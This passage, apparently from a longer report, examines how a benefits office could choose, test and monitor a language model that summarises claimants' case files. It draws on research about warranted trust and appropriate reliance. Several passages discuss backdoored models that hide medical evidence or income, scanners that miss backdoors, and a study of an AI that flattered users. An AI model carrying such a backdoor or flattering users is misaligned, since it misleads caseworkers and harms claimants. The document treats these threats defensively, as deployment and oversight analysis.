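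The compromise is weakest when the developer planted or carelessly let in a fault that no user could have found. Despite the exemption, the patient could still sue such a developer for negligence or deliberate harm, because the directive leaves other national liability rules in place. But she would have to prove her claim and find a defendant who could pay. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover damages from anyone, but doesn't require them to. A scheme funded by companies that profit from open models would protect the patient without discouraging volunteers.

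An exemption from liability seems reasonable for a university or a volunteer, but not for a company that gives away model weights to win customers for its paid service. The exemption makes little difference to anonymous uploaders, because victims couldn't find them anyway. An office that installs an anonymous uploader's model has no one to recover its costs from, so it should set aside money to compensate claimants.

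## Deciding how far to rely and how closely to monitor

By now the benefits office could have test results, a backdoor scan, a contract and perhaps an auditor's report. It still has to decide how much of a case file a caseworker should read after reading the summary. The more she reads, the less time the summary saves her, but if she reads none of the file, the claimant depends entirely on the model. The evidence protects claimants only if the people using the model respond to it, and experiments suggest that they often respond to other things.

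### Trust that depends on the model's quality

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to test whether trust is warranted, that is, whether someone trusts the other party because it is trustworthy. On their account, a person trusts a model to keep a "contract", which is a particular behaviour she expects of it, such as including all the medical evidence in a summary. She must also have something to lose if it fails. The model is trustworthy for that contract if it is capable of keeping it, and her trust is warranted if this capability is what causes her trust. Researchers can look for the cause in three steps:

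1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse at the task, for example by damaging it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

If their trust hardly changes, it probably had some other cause. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a well-designed interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But someone who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, like that of the patient who finds a good doctor by picking a name at random. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

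The office could try this test on old files. Suppose caseworkers open the full file after reading 20% of the summaries, and the office then secretly removes any mention of an important document from half of the summaries. If the caseworkers still open 20% of the files, their trust doesn't depend on the model's quality. They aren't necessarily careless, though, because a summary that omits a doctor's letter looks just like a summary of a file that never contained one.

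For faults like this, the model's quality can affect a caseworker's trust only through the office. Somebody there has to compare summaries with files, notice when the results get worse, and tell staff to read more of the files. If the manager would have let staff skim the files regardless of the test results, the office's trust is unwarranted, no matter how many tests it ran.

Jacovi and colleagues also treat warrant as a matter of degree, measured by how much trust changes when trustworthiness changes. If the office's scanner detects only 10% of backdoors, the office's trust is only weakly warranted, because it would nearly always trust a model with a backdoor as much as a clean one.

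### Whether checking is a sign of distrust

It seems odd to check up on a model that one trusts. Annette Baier thought that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". If so, an office that tests 3,000 summaries and then samples more every month shows little trust in the model. Yet careful offices like this one seem the most likely to trust the right models.

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, responds by treating trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has, rather than as reliance plus an extra factor. This quantity measures how efficient the reliance is. It is higher when the person puts less effort into monitoring, and when she is more confident that relying on the system will benefit her. Ferrario also expects reliance to be appropriate, meaning that people follow the system when it is right and not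 when it is wrong, and calibrated, meaning that their reliance results from what the system can do.

His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but to do this he studies its documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort, so they trust the system more than he does. But what Bob learns may justify less checking next year. Even if hospital rules still require certain checks, his trust can grow as he becomes more confident in the system.

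This resolves most of the puzzle, because the office can check a lot now in order to check less later. But the account has some strange consequences. It implies that an office that suspects its model and reads every file in full still trusts the model a little, because it still relies on it. A manager with a large backlog has more to gain from the summaries, so he may count as trusting the model more than a manager who has the same evidence but no backlog. Ferrario's requirement that trust be calibrated to the model's capabilities limits this problem, since a backlog is not one of those capabilities. He acknowledges that researchers have yet to test the account systematically.

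Efficiency also depends on whose costs the office counts. An office that counted only its own might never read a full file, because the claimant bears most of the loss from an omission. Suppose that reading a full file costs 6 euros in staff time and catches nearly every omission, and that an important omission costs the claimant 3,600 euros. Counting both costs, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an omission is above 6 in 3,600, or 1 in 600. The 3,000 clean tests ruled out a rate above about 1 in 1,000 for ordinary files, so caseworkers can reasonably skim those. If the office has tested only 300 handwritten files, it can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. The true rate may be much lower, but caseworkers should keep reading handwritten files until about 1,800 have tested clean.

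### Measuring reliance

A model's failure rate doesn't show whether caseworkers rely on it when they should. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this by having people make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
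- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Suppose the office tries this with old claims whose correct decisions it knows. A caseworker decides from the file, reads the model's summary and can then change her decision. In 40 cases, caseworkers are wrong at first and the summary points to the right decision. They switch in 30 of these, so their relative AI reliance is 0.75. In another 20 cases, they are right at first and the summary points to the wrong decision. They keep their decision in only 8 of these, so their relative self-reliance is 0.40. In the other 12, they show overreliance by giving up a correct decision.

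The summaries still helped caseworkers, who were right in 20 of these 60 cases alone and in 38 with the summaries. But they would have been right in 40 if they had always followed the summary. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so these caseworkers' reliance narrowly falls short. They would have met the standard by holding firm in 11 of the 20 cases instead of 8.

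One ratio alone can be misleading, since someone who always follows the AI scores a perfect 1 for accepting correct advice and 0 for rejecting incorrect advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that, compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, explanations that included examples made people better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting incorrect advice.

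Both ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on it. If both were wrong, the claimant still loses her money. Caseworkers in the trial form a view before reading the summary, whereas they normally read the summary first and may never form a view of their own, so the office's 0.40 may be too optimistic. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that research on their validity in different fields is still limited.

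### What changes people's reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when it explains its answers. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them help from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

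| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Overall, people often agreed with wrong answers, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong.

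People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. This evidence is weaker because only three explanations contained contradictions and the researchers hadn't planned them.

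Most participants (189 of 308) didn't click on a single link to the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Links can also reassure people who don't open them, since *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that the mere presence of citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers.

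Other experiments also suggest that explanations do more to make people accept advice than to help them reject it. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, 199 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, but relative self-reliance stayed at about 0.7. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

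The office should therefore have the model link each statement in a summary to the page it came from, and shouldn't expect a fluent explanation to help. The links would expose an invented payslip but not a letter that the summary left out. Ordinary software could list every document in the file and mark those the summary never cites, which would make an uncited doctor's letter from June hard to miss.

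### Whether an "open source" label raises trust

There appears to be no published experiment on whether people trust a model more when it is labelled "open source". Supporters of open models often assume that openness makes people trust AI more. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), for example, argues that transparency is a powerful way to improve trust and that open source is the best way to be transparent.

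The closest evidence concerns government algorithms. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested two kinds of transparency, making an algorithm accessible and explaining its decisions, in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, though the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China and again found that explanations raised trust. If these results carry over to language models, telling a claimant why she lost her benefit may raise her trust more than publishing the model's weights.

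More trust isn't necessarily better. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind increased citizens' trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content. Trust that arises this way is unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because explaining a bad algorithm would increase trust in it too.

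A label might also change how much people say they trust an AI system without changing how much they rely on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's stated trust but had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

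An experiment on the "open source" label should therefore measure behaviour as well as attitudes. Researchers could give all participants advice from the same model, tell only some of them that it was open source, and calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios for each group. If the label raised the first ratio and lowered the second, it would be making people less critical of the model but no better at judging it.

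### The office's decision

The office can reject the anonymous letter-summarising model at once, because it cannot find out who altered the model or why, and a scan might miss a well-hidden backdoor. The table shows the evidence the office could get for each of the other options, assuming the first two use a developer's original weights.

| | Open model on the office's servers | Same model at a hosting company | Closed model |
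|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it the model that passed the tests?** | Matching hashes | Comparison with the published weights | Checks for changes in the service |
| **Does it omit evidence?** | Test on 3,000 old files | Same test, through the host | Same test, through the provider |
| **Does it have a backdoor?** | Scan of the weights | Same scan, if the host runs those weights | Developer's statements, perhaps an audit |
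| **Are claimants' details safe?** | Review of the office's own security | Contract, perhaps an audit | Contract, perhaps an audit |
| **Who must help after a failure?** | Nobody outside the office | The host, as far as the contract requires | The provider, usually up to a financial limit |
| **Routine monitoring** | Compare 100 random files with their summaries each quarter | Compare 100 a month, and check the host's model monthly | Compare 100 a month, check for changes weekly, and retest each new version |

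Any audit in the table would help only as far as its assurance level allows.

Monitoring is lightest when the model runs on the office's own servers, because nobody else can change it there. The office still has to do some monitoring because the files change, as when the government introduces a new form. Checking 100 files a month takes about 33 hours. If an update made the model omit evidence from 2% of files, a month's sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one affected file. If the rate rose only to 0.5%, the chance would be 39% in one month but about 95% over six.

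Under all three arrangements, a caseworker should read the whole file if it is of a kind the office has barely tested, and before she refuses any claim. Missing evidence does claimants the most harm when it leads to a refusal. Reading the file before a refusal also protects them from a backdoor that hides medical evidence, since the 3,000 clean tests could easily have missed one. It does less to stop an applicant who uses a backdoor to hide his income, because the caseworker would be approving that claim.

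Ticking a box marked "file read" doesn't show that a caseworker understood the file. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that people can satisfy a rule that asks only for approval without understanding what they approve. He wants each important decision to come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. A caseworker might write, "Refused because there is no medical evidence after June; a later doctor's letter could change this." A colleague or the claimant could then look for the letter. The office could also slip old files with deliberately incomplete summaries into a caseworker's practice cases to check whether she still notices what is missing.

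The hosting company is probably the best choice for an office with no in-house security specialists. Running the model on its own servers would give the office the best evidence about it, but one badly configured server could expose every claimant's file. A closed provider would also take over the technical work, but if it withdrew the model, the office would have to start again with another one. With open weights, the office could move the same model to a different host and rerun its own tests. The contract should require the host to keep the version fixed, give notice before any change, delete the files promptly and accept responsibility for omissions. Caseworkers should read every file in full for the first three months, and read less after that only if the comparisons go well.

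Several things could change this choice. If the city already ran secure servers for its medical records, the office could use those and skip the monthly checks on a host. If the host's service didn't match the published weights and the host couldn't explain why, the office should find another host. A large difference in quality between the open and closed models would matter most. Suppose the open model omitted important evidence from 15 of the 3,000 files and the closed model from none. That rate of 1 in 200 is well above the 1 in 600 at which reading every file becomes worthwhile, so the open model's summaries would save almost no work. The office should then choose the closed model, provided the contract protects claimants' details. If none of the models did well enough for caseworkers to stop reading most files in full, the office would be better off without a summariser.
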